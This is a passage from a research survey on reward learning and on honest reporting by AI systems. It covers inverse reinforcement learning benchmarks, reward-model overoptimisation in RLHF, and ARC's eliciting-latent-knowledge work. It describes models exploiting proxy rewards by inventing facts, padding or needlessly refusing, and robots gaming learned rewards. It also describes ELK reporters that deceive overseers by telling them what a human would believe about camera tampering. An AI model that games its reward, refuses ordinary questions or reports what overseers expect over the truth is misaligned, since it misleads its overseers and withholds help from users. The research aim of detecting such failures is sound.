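to the reward for moving from state *s* to state *s*′, where γ is the factor by which each step of delay shrinks a reward. Each state's potential enters with a plus sign on arrival and a minus sign on departure. Over a long enough run everything cancels except −φ for the starting state, which is the same for every plan. The best plan therefore stays the best, and no amount of behaviour can reveal φ.

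This ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment stays the same. It can cause trouble in a new environment if the learned reward depends only on the state and the action, because the added terms then depend on the old environment's dynamics. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, cites a 2022 proof that demonstrations from environments with sufficiently different dynamics guarantee transfer, even if they don't determine the reward completely. Varied environments don't solve the planner problem, since an anti-rational planner with a negated reward fits the behaviour in all of them.

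Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, ask how much such ambiguity matters for a particular use. They call all the rewards that fit the feedback the feasible set. Most existing methods pick an arbitrary member of this set and treat it as the truth. They propose choosing whatever has the smallest loss in the worst case:

min<sub>x</sub> max<sub>r</sub> L(r, x)

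Here *x* is the thing to deploy, *r* ranges over the feasible set, and L is the loss if *r* is the true reward.

Suppose we want to know how strongly someone prefers one route to another, and the feedback shows only that the difference in reward is between 0.1 and 0.7. The robust answer is 0.4, which can't be off by more than 0.3, whereas an arbitrary choice from that range could be off by 0.6. If we only need to know which route the person prefers, the feedback is enough. A test that requires the exact reward may therefore wrongly fail a method for not finding information that the data doesn't contain.

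### RiskyPath

In a known-answer experiment, the researcher chooses the planner as well as the reward. Freire and colleagues used optimal experts in their 2020 suite, so their algorithms didn't have to work out which actions were mistakes, which is the part of the problem that Christiano considers central. An algorithm that fails on the suite has therefore failed at an easier version of the problem.

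The experiments covered six kinds of algorithm. Five learn from demonstrations: maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, its "causal" successor, behavioural cloning (which copies the expert's actions directly), GAIL, and a variant of GAIL that also produces a reward function. The sixth learns from comparisons between stretches of behaviour. Each run lasted 500,000 steps, mostly with default settings.

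In RiskyPath, the agent can take a safe route to the goal through an intermediate state or try a shortcut. The shortcut leads with equal probability to the goal, where the reward is 1, or to a trap, where it is −100. The safe route therefore earns 1, and the shortcut earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−100) = −49.5 on average.

The full specification in the paper's appendix changes the totals but not the ranking. An episode lasts five steps, the agent collects the current state's reward at every step, and it can't leave the goal or the trap. If we count the start as the first step, the totals are:

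| Sequence of states | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Start, intermediate state, then the goal for three steps | 3 |
| Start, then the goal for four steps | 4 |
| Start, then the trap for four steps | −400 |

The shortcut now averages −198, against 3 for the safe route. (The appendix also lists the shortcut's two destinations as the intermediate state and the goal. This must be a slip, because the trap would then be unreachable and the shortcut would be the better choice. The main text and the diagram have the goal and the trap.)

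Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning assumes that a demonstrator produces each trajectory τ, a whole sequence of states and actions, with probability

p(τ) ∝ exp R(τ),

where R(τ) is its total reward. The lucky shortcut has weight e<sup>4</sup> and the safe route e<sup>3</sup>, so a demonstrator with the true reward should produce the lucky shortcut about 2.7 times as often. The unlucky shortcut has weight e<sup>−400</sup> and should almost never happen. No real demonstrator can behave this way, because anyone who takes the shortcut falls into the trap half the time.

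A more careful version of the formula also multiplies each trajectory's weight by the probability of its chance events. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds, using the same kind of example, that this isn't enough. The extra factor penalises the lucky shortcut by only log 2 ≈ 0.69, for its one coin toss. In RiskyPath, reaching the goal a step early is worth 1, so the lucky shortcut still gets about 1.36 times the weight of the safe route. This depends on the agent receiving the reward at every step. If it received the reward only once, on arrival, the penalty would give the safe route more weight.

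The expert in the demonstrations always takes the safe route. Under this formula, the true reward explains the expert's behavior poorly, and an agent that planned with the same formula would gamble even with the true reward. As Freire and colleagues expected, the maximum entropy algorithm did badly, while the causal version, which assumes that a demonstrator chooses actions and chance determines the outcomes, did well. The other algorithms avoided the problem because they work with individual actions instead of whole trajectories.

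The experiment in a four-state world confirmed a flaw that Brian Ziebart, who introduced the maximum entropy method, had already described in 2010. The flaw appears only when outcomes depend on chance. Because it is in the formula, a larger environment or a bigger network won't remove it.

### Early endings and uninformative data

In the early-termination tasks, each implementation of GAIL passed one task and failed its mirror image because of a flaw in the code. The *Primer* explains how a learned reward can have a fixed sign regardless of the data. Let *D* be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an action came from the expert. Two common rewards are log *D*, which is always negative, and −log(1 − *D*), which is always positive. If the terminal state is worth zero, the first always gives the agent an incentive to end the episode early, and the second always gives it an incentive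 to continue.

In Hopper, a standard benchmark with a simulated one-legged robot, such a bias can be mistaken for skill, because a constant positive reward until the robot falls is enough to produce seemingly competent behaviour. The *Primer* recommends comparing algorithms in environments where every episode has the same length.

The algorithm that learns from comparisons failed the early-termination tasks in another way. It compared stretches of equal length, and since every state has the same reward, all the stretches were equally good. The comparisons therefore carried no information, and the algorithm kept its initial random reward function. Some runs matched the expert by luck and others were no better than random. A single run would not have shown this variation.

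The demonstrations in the InitShift task were uninformative by design. The expert starts at the root of a small tree and goes to the best leaf, but the learner starts on a branch that the expert never visits. Every algorithm that relied on demonstrations failed, but this is weak evidence against them because the demonstrations don't show which leaf on the learner's branch is better. The comparison-based algorithm succeeded because it could compare the learner's own attempts.

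That algorithm often failed at another task, in which only one exact sequence of ten choices earns any reward, because it can't learn to prefer a sequence it never tries. Freire and colleagues suspected that it settled too early on what currently looked best, so they made it take a random action 10% of the time when collecting behaviour to compare. It then scored similarly or substantially higher on every task.

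Newer methods do better in small worlds. *GRACE* (2025) uses a language model and an evolutionary search to infer reward functions from demonstrations. In BabyAI, a collection of grid tasks with written instructions, agents trained on the inferred rewards matched agents trained on the true ones in several tasks. GAIL failed completely there, even with 2,000 expert demonstrations per task. Occasionally the inferred reward was correct about the goal but gave too little guidance along the way for an agent to learn the right behaviour. Adding intermediate rewards helped considerably.

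### Matching the true reward for the wrong reason

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, looked inside learned rewards instead of only scoring the resulting behaviour. They made learning unusually easy by training a network directly on the true reward for each move an expert made. In CoinFlipGoal, one of their environments, an agent in a small grid earns a reward of 1 when it covers a goal block, which can be in either of two corners.

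The learned reward closely matched the true one on moves from this environment. But the researchers measured which pixels affected its output and found that it depended almost entirely on the picture after the move. The true reward also depends on the picture before the move, which shows where the goal was. They guessed that the network had learned the shortcut of outputting 0 if a goal block is visible and 1 otherwise. This works in CoinFlipGoal because the only goal block disappears from view when the agent covers it.

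They checked the guess with pictures that could not occur in training. When the picture had no goal block, the network gave a reward close to 1, although the agent had achieved nothing. When there was a goal block in each of the two corners, it gave about 0 when the agent reached one of them.

The researchers then trained an agent on the faulty reward in this two-goal environment. It earned almost exactly as much true reward as an agent trained on the correct reward. The faulty reward was about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly lower for everything else, so reaching a goal was still the best thing to do. To find a case where the flaw would be catastrophic, Michaud and colleagues imagined, but did not test, adding an object that removes all the goal blocks when the agent touches it. An agent trained on the learned reward would then go to that object and earn no true reward.

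In the Atari game Seaquest, a learned reward relied mostly on the score shown on the screen. The reward became very noisy when the score was removed, but an agent trained on the noisy reward still averaged 540 points, against 934 for one trained on the true reward. Looking inside a learned reward can therefore reveal that it follows the wrong rule, but finding out whether this matters still requires training an agent on it in the new environment.

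### High accuracy and poor behaviour

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) found worse consequences in three simulated robot tasks. In Reacher, an arm has to touch a target. In the other two, a robot feeds a person with a spoon or scratches an itch on their arm. The researchers used the true reward to label 52,326 comparisons between attempts, trained a reward network on the labels, and then trained a robot to maximise the network's output.

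| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success rate with the learned reward | Success rate with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

Tien and colleagues ruled out poor training as the cause of the failures by scoring both sets of robots with the learned rewards. In every task, the unsuccessful robots scored higher than the successful ones, so training had succeeded in optimizing the learned reward. In Reacher, for example, the unsuccessful robots scored 45 and the successful ones scored 3.

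The Reacher arm folded up and spun very fast. In the training data, faster movement was slightly correlated with higher reward, and the network had learned this correlation. Its comparisons were accurate because no attempt in the data spun that fast. In the feeding task, nearly all attempts approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a smaller *signed* distance, which keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

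Higher accuracy didn't always lead to better behaviour. When the researchers added noise to the labels, some networks with 99.5% accuracy on held-out comparisons led to worse behaviour than networks with 98.5% that had trained on less data. The researchers also measured how far each learned reward was from the true one, using a method that ignores harmless differences such as potentials. The rewards learned from noisy labels were closer to the truth on the training data than those learned from clean ones, but further from it on the states that the robots went on to visit. Penalising the robots for leaving the training data made things worse, because they learned to exploit the penalty as well.

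Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved results on Reacher. Itch scratching improved only when the researchers gave the network an extra input that said whether a scratch had occurred. When learning from real people, researchers won't have the true reward to show them which inputs are irrelevant. At least in the version in the table, the experiment used consistent labels from a known reward, so human error can't explain the failures there.

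### Language models and gold rewards

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. As in other reward learning, developers normally have no true reward to check the reward model against.

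In 2023, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model, the "gold" model, in place of people, as *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. A smaller reward model, the proxy, learns from the gold model's judgements, and the language model trains against the proxy. Researchers can then score every response with both reward models. As training moved the language model further from its starting point, the proxy reward kept rising while the gold reward peaked and then fell, according to the summary in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). The gold model's scores are correct only by stipulation, so the experiment tests whether a proxy can replace the gold model, whatever the gold model's own faults.

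Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, repeated this kind of experiment with small language models from two families, Qwen and Llama. Their gold reward was the average of two larger reward models, and it agreed with independent AI judges on about 86% of a sample of comparisons. To measure how much of the improvement was real, they calculated

1 − (gain in gold reward) / (gain in proxy reward).

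The result is 0 if all of the gain is real and 1 if none of it is. It was between 0.41 and 0.66 at the end of training, so roughly half of the apparent improvement did not show up in the gold reward. The gold reward levelled off instead of falling. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the penalty for drifting from the original model. When they loosened the penalty in an exploratory run, the gold reward fell slightly.

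A Qwen proxy and a Llama proxy were matched so that both agreed with the gold reward on 79.8% of new comparisons, but training against them produced opposite faults. Asked about studies, laws and towns that don't exist, models trained against the Qwen proxy invented details 97 to 100% of the time, up from 83 to 95% before this training. Models trained against the Llama proxy changed much more. They left 67 to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, usually explaining how to look up the answer, compared with 10 to 21% before.

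Neither proxy checked facts, but the Qwen proxy gave higher scores to confident detail and the Llama proxy to displays of diligence. Both also barely penalized sycophancy (here, agreeing with a wrong answer the user suggests), which the gold reward penalized heavily. Sycophancy didn't increase, however, because neither proxy gave extra reward for it. Predicting which fault would grow therefore required knowing what each proxy rewarded too much, because overall accuracy didn't show this.

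*Chasing the Tail* (2025) gives a mathematical reason why overall accuracy can mislead. It compares a proxy that reverses the ranking of the best responses with one that reverses the ranking of the worst. Training pushes a model towards responses that the proxy scores highly, so mistakes about the worst responses soon stop mattering. Mistakes about the best ones may be hard to notice after a little training, but with more training the quality of the responses collapses. Wang and colleagues' proxies and the spinning arm both fit this pattern, in which errors matter only once training pushes the model towards them.

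Updating the proxy during training doesn't always stop the language model from exploiting it. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) used an expert model's judgements as the known answer and repeatedly retrained a proxy on them. When the proxy learned only from the expert's numerical scores, it agreed with the expert again after each update, but the language model always exploited it again within 200 steps. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written feedback was much more resistant to exploitation.

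The strength of the penalty for drifting matters a great deal. Write π₀ for the original model's probability of giving response *y* to prompt *x*, and β for the strength of the penalty. The model that best balances reward against drift is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. If the proxy overrates a response by 1, its weight is too large by a factor of exp(1/β). This is about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) likewise finds that the effect of the proxy's errors grows exponentially as the penalty becomes weaker.

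### Reading a language model's reward from its behaviour

The same formula can run backwards. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, took language models that had trained on five known reward models and tried to recover each reward from the responses alone. Solving the formula for the reward gives

R(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

A response has a high reward if training made it much more likely. The last term is unknown but the same for all responses to one prompt, so it doesn't affect which of them is better. To avoid calculating these probabilities directly, the researchers trained a network to distinguish the trained model's response from several by the original model.

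The recovered rewards ranked responses much as the true ones did, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.89 and agreement on 84 to 88% of pairs. The researchers then trained new models on the recovered rewards. In head-to-head comparisons with models trained on the true rewards, the new models won 46 to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean that the judge could not tell them apart.

This is about as close as the experiments here come to recovering a known reward from behaviour, and it depends on knowing the planner. The optimum of reinforcement learning with a drift penalty is exactly the model that the formula describes, and the researchers could also sample from the model from before training. Nobody has an equivalent formula for how people turn their wishes into actions, or a record of how a person behaved before having any wishes.

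The method also recovers the reward that a model was trained on, including any faults that make it differ from what the developers wanted. This makes it useful for finding those faults. Beigi and colleagues broke the recovered rewards into parts and identified some that favoured padding or needless refusals. But to tell the faulty parts from the good ones, they needed perhaps 100 to 500 responses that someone had already labelled as exploiting the reward.

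## Can a reporter be made honest when the predictor is simple?

Beigi and colleagues could recover a language model's reward because they knew how training had turned that reward into behaviour. Christiano and colleagues had a similar advantage when they asked how to get a model to report the information it has. They assumed a predictor whose workings they could describe completely, so they could say what an honest reporter would answer. They looked for a training method that would produce such a reporter, but did not find one that works in every case of this kind.

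### The SmartVault

The vault in the diamond example is called the SmartVault. Its owner can't work the machinery, so an AI system considers many sequences of actions and carries out one whose predicted video people would like. Many sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might stop a thief and another might replace the diamond with a fake, and the two videos could look the same.

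A capable enough system might find a plan that fools all the cameras, even if the owner installs more, so Christiano and colleagues would rather rely on a reporter. The reporter is trained on questions about situations that people understand, for instance because a weak AI is operating the machinery and any tampering is obvious.

In the degenerate case, the predictor does inference in one Bayes net, and the people who label the training data reason with another. The predictor might have a variable for each point in space that records what is there. The people might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". To answer a question about the diamond, an honest reporter can search the predictor's points for the diamond, then check which human category that point belongs to. A reporter that converts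 the predictor's variables into human ones in this way is called a direct translator.

A human simulator uses only the actions and the video, including the predicted part, to work out what a person who saw them would believe. It ignores everything else the predictor has worked out. Here is how the two reporters would answer the question "Is the diamond in the room?"

| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
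|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view of the camera | No | No |
| A thief takes it while the camera shows a convincing fake picture | No | Yes |

Only situations like the first two are in the training data, because people would label the third one wrongly. The two reporters therefore get the same score in training, and more data of the same kind can't distinguish them. Mistakes in the labels would favor the human simulator, because it copies them and the direct translator loses points for correct answers.

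No trained network is this simple, but Christiano and colleagues reject a method if it fails in this case, because they want one that never fails and expect real predictors to do some of their reasoning in this way. They also thought the models of 2021 were too weak to show the problem in experiments. These are good reasons to look for failures in the simple case, but they don't show how often the same failures would occur in a real model.

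### Can better labels separate the two reporters?

A trusted person could operate the SmartVault, try to fool other people, and label the results with what really happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could think of, and the operator exploits one of them. An observer who thinks of only a few others will see nothing wrong, so a reporter that simulates this observer will answer wrongly and lose points.

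However, a better human simulator could check all hundred vulnerabilities and give the right answer every time, but still miss an attack that depends on physics no human understands. AI assistants could teach the operator some of that physics, but training them to explain everything the predictor knows might take far more computing power than training the predictor did. Improving the labels makes the human simulator more sophisticated but doesn't rule it out.

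Christiano and colleagues therefore turned to regularisers, extra terms in training that penalise a reporter for something other than wrong answers. If the two reporters answer the training questions equally well, the penalty determines which one training favours.

### Penalising complexity

A human simulator needs a model of how people think the world works and a procedure for drawing conclusions from it. A direct translator only needs a definition of each human concept in terms of the predictor's variables. If those definitions are short, a complexity penalty will favour the translator.

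But the definitions can get longer as the predictor gets larger, while the human simulator stays the same length because it takes only the video and the actions from the predictor. The following example uses invented numbers, with people using 1,000 concepts and the human simulator taking 1,000,000 bits to describe.

| What the predictor's variables describe | Bits to define one human concept | Direct translator | Human simulator | Shorter reporter |
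|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid objects | 200 | 200,000 | 1,000,000 | Translator |
| Molecules | 900 | 900,000 | 1,000,000 | Translator |
| Atoms | 2,000 | 2,000,000 | 1,000,000 | Simulator |
| Fields | 5,000 | 5,000,000 | 1,000,000 | Simulator |

An experimenter who tried the penalty on the first two predictors would get an honest reporter both times and couldn't tell from the answers that the method was about to fail. They would have to measure the lengths as well to notice that the translator's advantage had shrunk from 800,000 bits to 100,000.

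Training a separate reporter for each question helps. To answer one question about diamonds, the translator in the last row might need only 5,000 bits, while the simulator still needs most of its model of human thinking. The simulator then needs fewer bits than the translator only if a single concept takes about a million bits to define. Christiano and colleagues think a large enough predictor could have concepts that complex. They admit that the example from physics is unrealistic and that nobody could extend it forever, because the physical world is finitely complex.

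They made the argument more precise with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. All other cells die or stay dead. The predictor models individual cells, while the people see only how many cells are alive in large blocks and explain these counts in terms of objects. For example, they know of an object of size 5 that moves diagonally.

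The translator must store the exact pattern of cells for every object. An object of 10,000 cells needs a pattern of about 10,000 entries, though people might still describe it by its size, direction and speed. The translator also needs more time to check a larger pattern. Comparing this time with the simulator's assumes that people's observations become coarser as objects get larger. Otherwise the simulator's work would grow too.

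### Penalising computing time

A penalty on computing time looks more promising. The human simulator has to work out an answer from the video, while the translator can look up what the predictor has already computed. A large predictor is again a problem, because a translator that has to read many of its 10<sup>13</sup> variables could take longer than simulating a person. But on difficult questions, the simulator may need to reason for longer and longer to keep up, so the translator could remain faster no matter how large the predictor became.

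Whether this happens depends on the training questions. The simulator answers easy questions in a fixed time, so the translator is slower if the predictor is large enough. Neither reporter can answer some hard questions, such as what an encrypted message says, so those questions give neither an advantage. The method needs questions that the predictor has already solved in making its forecast but that the simulator could solve only with a lot of extra computation. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that someone might construct such a dataset.

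Another proposal was to penalise a reporter for relying on conclusions that the predictor reaches late. Suppose a thief hides the theft behind a fake screen, which later rips. The translator can report the theft as soon as the predictor has worked out that it will happen. The human simulator has to wait for the end of the video to find out whether people will see the rip.

A more careful thief defeats this penalty. He first rigs the camera so that it will always show a safe diamond, and he will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once he has rigged the camera, people will certainly *believe* the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain whether he will take it. The quickest reporter outputs "safe" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so.

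### Penalising reporters that work with many predictors

A direct translator is specific to one predictor. For example, it might decide whether a diamond is in the room by checking whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, which would produce nonsense with most other predictors. A human simulator, however, would work with any predictor that represents the video in the same way. Training could therefore penalise reporters that give sensible answers with many different predictors, in addition to penalising complexity.

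A dishonest reporter can get around this by storing a description of its intended predictor. If it finds that predictor, it simulates a person, and otherwise it gives nonsensical answers. Like the translator, it works with only one predictor, and storing the description makes it longer by the length of that description. The next table also uses invented numbers, on the assumption that the new penalty rules out the ordinary human simulator.

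| Predictor | Bits to describe the predictor | Direct translator | Human simulator with a stored description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 100,000 | 200,000 | 1,100,000 |
| Large and irregular | 10,000,000 | 5,000,000 | 11,000,000 |
| Large and regular | 50,000 | 5,000,000 | 1,050,000 |

Adding the new penalty gives the honest reporter the lower total penalty when the predictor is large and irregular, a case where the complexity penalty fails by itself. It doesn't help when the predictor is large and regular. A model of physics could be regular because it may have an enormous number of atoms that all obey the same few laws. The Game of Life is another example, since its rules fit in two or three sentences however large the grid is.

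"Simple" can therefore mean having few variables or having a short description. The first helps the complexity penalty, because the translation is then short. The second hurts the new penalty if the predictor also has many variables. Most researchers would probably build the small predictor first, and both methods pass the test on it. To find the flaws, they would need one test with more variables and another with many variables and a regular predictor, so they have to work out how a method might fail before they know which simple case to try.

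These arguments are about the lengths of ideal reporters. Nobody has measured those lengths for a frontier model, and training doesn't search through all reporters and pick the shortest. So the penalties might work in practice, but without a guarantee.

### Comparing answers across situations

Another penalty applies to suspicious patterns across many answers. In this example, a robber will take the diamond unless the SmartVault stops him, which it does 1% of the time. Some of the system's action sequences repeatedly access one part of the computer's memory. The predictor gives these sequences a 49% chance of corrupting the camera so that the diamond looks safe. People notice the memory access but don't know what it does, so they put the chance of tampering at 1%.

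With these sequences, the diamond looks safe in about half of the predicted videos. The translator attributes nearly all of those videos to tampering. The human simulator attributes half to tampering and half to a successful defence, because a person would find the two explanations equally likely. So the simulator reports each explanation in about 25% of all cases, but hardly ever both together. If the two were independent, they would occur together in about 6% of cases. A person who looked at all the answers could notice this pattern, even if each answer seemed reasonable by itself.

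A dishonest reporter might adjust its answers to hide the pattern. It would first have to find where people's expectations are wrong, and doing this by running a huge predictor many times would be slow. But it might find the same errors with much less computation by using a model only twice as large as the human one. Christiano and colleagues suspect that this kind of cheating is possible, though they concede that their argument is far from conclusive.

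### What the ELK prize added

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new proposals. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 entries and $274,000 in awards, made up of 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. To win a prize, a proposal had to overcome all the counterexamples the center had listed. The center then explained how each winning approach could still fail. It had already considered most of the ideas, but some entries contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to it.

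Sam Marks, one of the winners, proposed penalising reporters whose answers change abruptly when the world changes only slightly. For example, a series of thieves might raise a fake screen in front of the camera, each faster than the last, until one does it between two frames. The direct translator describes the last two attempts in nearly the same way, while the human simulator reports a theft every time until the last, when it reports that the diamond is safe. To apply the penalty, however, we need to measure how much the world has changed. The change in the predictor's internal state is an unreliable measure if the predictor stores sentences, because adding the word "not" barely changes a sentence but greatly changes its meaning.

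Three winning entries proposed building on the small case by training a series of predictors, each slightly more complex than the last, and a reporter for each. The first predictor would be so simple that the direct translator is the shortest reporter. After that, training would penalise only the change from one reporter to the next. With the invented numbers above, each of a thousand updates to the translator might take 5,000 bits, whereas switching to the human simulator would take a million bits at once. The center compares this to a common hope among machine-learning researchers, that a model which learns honesty early will stay honest because small updates are enough to preserve it.

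The center's counterexample is a predictor that acquires a second way of modelling the world. A predictor that reasons about objects in the Game of Life might also begin to simulate individual cells, at first giving the simulation only 1% of the weight in its forecasts. The forecasts would change gradually, but the translator would suddenly need a complete second dictionary. If that dictionary is longer than the human simulator, training will favour adding the simulator instead. The reporter is then honest only about what the predictor represents in the old way. In this case, a reporter made honest on the small predictor doesn't stay fully honest as the predictor grows, even if training scales it up in tiny steps.

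Some entrants suggested training reporters in simulations where the designer knows everything that happens, which would turn the problem into a known-answer test. The center doubted that anyone could build simulations varied and realistic enough. A predictor trained only in simulations would be worse at forecasting the real world. If the predictor were trained on both simulated and real data, a reporter could translate honestly in the simulations but not in the real world.

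### Finding a glider

Christiano later tried looking for the reason behind a prediction instead of penalising bad reporters. The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life*, which he wrote in 2022, explains the idea with a simple example. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears after four steps, one cell further along a diagonal.

Suppose some scientists know nothing about the Game of Life and see only two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires when it detects a live cell, which happens in 0.1% of steps. In 0.01% of steps, A fires and B fires exactly 100 steps later. That is a hundred times as often as the 0.0001% expected if the sensors were independent, so the scientists guess that some object travels from A to B. They train a model that reproduces the readings, and the model happens to work by filling a grid at random, with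 10% of the cells alive, and applying the game's rules for 1,000 steps.

The known answer is the glider, a five-cell pattern. The method has to locate it inside the model without labelled examples, by searching for an argument that explains why B so often fires after A. Treating every cell as independent doesn't explain this. A better argument is that a glider appears in the starting grid with a probability of about 0.004% per cell, meets no obstacles, and travels from A to B in 100 steps. This predicts a rate of about 0.004%, which is still too low but 40 times higher than chance. To decide whether a glider caused a new pair of readings, the scientists check whether one appeared and had a clear path.

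The method has trouble with a glider gun, an arrangement of cells that keeps producing gliders. The method is based on the assumption that gliders form by chance in the starting grid, so it would flag the gun's gliders as anomalies even though they are real. In the SmartVault, a detector of this kind might reject any unusual plan, even one that protects the diamond. As a remedy, Christiano suggested looking for the *latest* common cause of both readings, which would be the glider itself and not whatever produced it. He wasn't sure this would work.

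Another difficulty is that almost any new example has some property that was rare in training. An argument could explain the training data using only examples without this property, and the method would then flag the new example even if it was an ordinary glider. He hoped to rule out such arguments by requiring every part of an argument to contribute to the explanation, but he didn't have a precise rule.

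### Telling primes from Carmichael numbers

The glider method needs a way to tell which of several mechanisms caused a prediction. Christiano's hardest example of this problem comes from tests for prime numbers. To apply the Fermat test to a number *n*, we choose a smaller number *a*, compute *a<sup>n</sup>*, and check whether the remainder after dividing by *n* is *a*. With *n* = 7 and *a* = 2, we get 128, which leaves a remainder of 2, so 7 passes. With *n* = 15 and the same *a*, we get 32,768, which leaves a remainder of 8, so 15 fails.

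Every prime passes the test for every choice of *a*. So do a few other numbers, called Carmichael numbers. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. 561 passes because subtracting 1 from each of its factors gives 2, 10 and 16, which all happen to divide 560.

In Christiano's analogy, passing the test corresponds to a camera that shows smiling people. A prime corresponds to people who really are happy, and a Carmichael number corresponds to a camera that has been tampered with. If we ask an AI to find a number that passes the test and also has some property that is rare among primes, it may give us a Carmichael number. Similarly, an AI that searches for plans that look good on camera may find one that tampers with the camera.

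Better tests, such as Miller–Rabin, can tell the two apart. Miller–Rabin uses the fact that if *n* is prime, a number's square leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *n* only if the number itself leaves a remainder of 1 or *n* − 1. For *n* = 561, the number 2<sup>280</sup> leaves a remainder of 1, but its square root 2<sup>140</sup> leaves a remainder of 67. This is neither 1 nor 560, so 561 can't be prime.

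It took mathematicians a long time to get from the Fermat test to fast, reliable primality tests, and Christiano saw no obvious way to automate that progress. This suggests a demanding known-answer test for any method meant to separate mechanisms, which is to give it the Fermat test and see whether it can produce a correct primality test without much help. If there is no efficient way to tell two mechanisms apart, penalties and better labels can't help, because the reporter that training is supposed to find doesn't exist.

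Christiano knew of no two clearly different mechanisms that are impossible to tell apart efficiently. Even so, he thought there was only about a 20% chance that a precise version of "different mechanisms can always be told apart" is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering. A failure on the prime-number case would refute a method that claims to work for every computation. It would be weaker evidence against a method for detecting camera tampering, since tampering may leave more traces than a numerical coincidence does.

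### From honest reporters to random networks

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* reports that, as of 2026, the Alignment Research Center has mostly postponed work on detecting anomalies by their mechanism, as in the glider case. The author can't say how such detection would work and doubts that anyone else at the center can. The center is mainly working on an earlier step, explaining why a network performs as well as it does.

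Explanations of a network's structure now have a measurable goal, which is to help estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling does in the same time. Sampling, the usual method, means running the network on many random inputs and averaging the outputs. With *N* inputs, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by *N*. If a network outputs 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, the variance is 0.25, so 10,000 samples give a typical error of √(0.25/10,000) = 0.005. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes that an algorithm that reads the network's weights can always meet this goal with the help of a suitable explanation. It calls this the matching sampling principle.

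The algorithm must not assume that the inputs it hasn't examined resemble the ones it has. Suppose there are 2<sup>n</sup> possible inputs, a rough analysis of the network predicts an average output of 0, and the output is 1 on each of the first hundred inputs examined. A sampler would estimate the average as 1, but the center's algorithm should estimate 100/2<sup>n</sup> unless it has found a reason in the network's structure to expect the same output on other inputs.

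This strict rule is meant for models that behave well on nearly every input but catastrophically on a few. If a catastrophe has a probability of 10<sup>−18</sup>, it would take about 10<sup>18</sup> samples to estimate it. But if analyzing the structure shows that the catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, about three million samples are enough.

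The Alignment Research Center began with networks whose weights are random, a degenerate case because training has not put any structure into them. Its paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports a method that estimates the average output of such a network without running it. For wide networks, the method is more accurate than sampling. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes methods the center has developed for random versions of several mathematical problems.

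Deeper networks are more difficult. The goal of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, a 2026 contest, was to predict each neuron's average activation from a network's weights, more accurately than by running the network many times (sampling). *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (Pepper, 2026) describes an entry that passes estimates through all 32 layers without sampling. However, sampling methods won the first phase on the raw score.

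Success on random networks is weak evidence that the algorithm will work on trained ones, where it needs an explanation of what the network learned. The center hopes to build that explanation by tracking the network as it trains. According to the 2026 account, the center doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and continued failure on good toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

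### Networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, provides trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters as toy examples. One family of networks takes a list of numbers and gives the position of the second largest. The challenge is to calculate a network's accuracy from its weights, and the known answer is the accuracy measured by running it.

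| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Measured accuracy | What the center achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | More than 99.99% | A full explanation |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less a full explanation |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | A partial explanation |

With only two numbers, the second largest is the smaller one. The researchers divided the possible inputs into regions in which the network's output follows a single linear formula. In two of the regions, the network weights its two inputs equally to within about 1 part in 2<sup>11</sup>. From this they calculated that the network should make a mistake about once in 2π × 2<sup>11</sup> ≈ 13,000 attempts, which is very close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate as accurately by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

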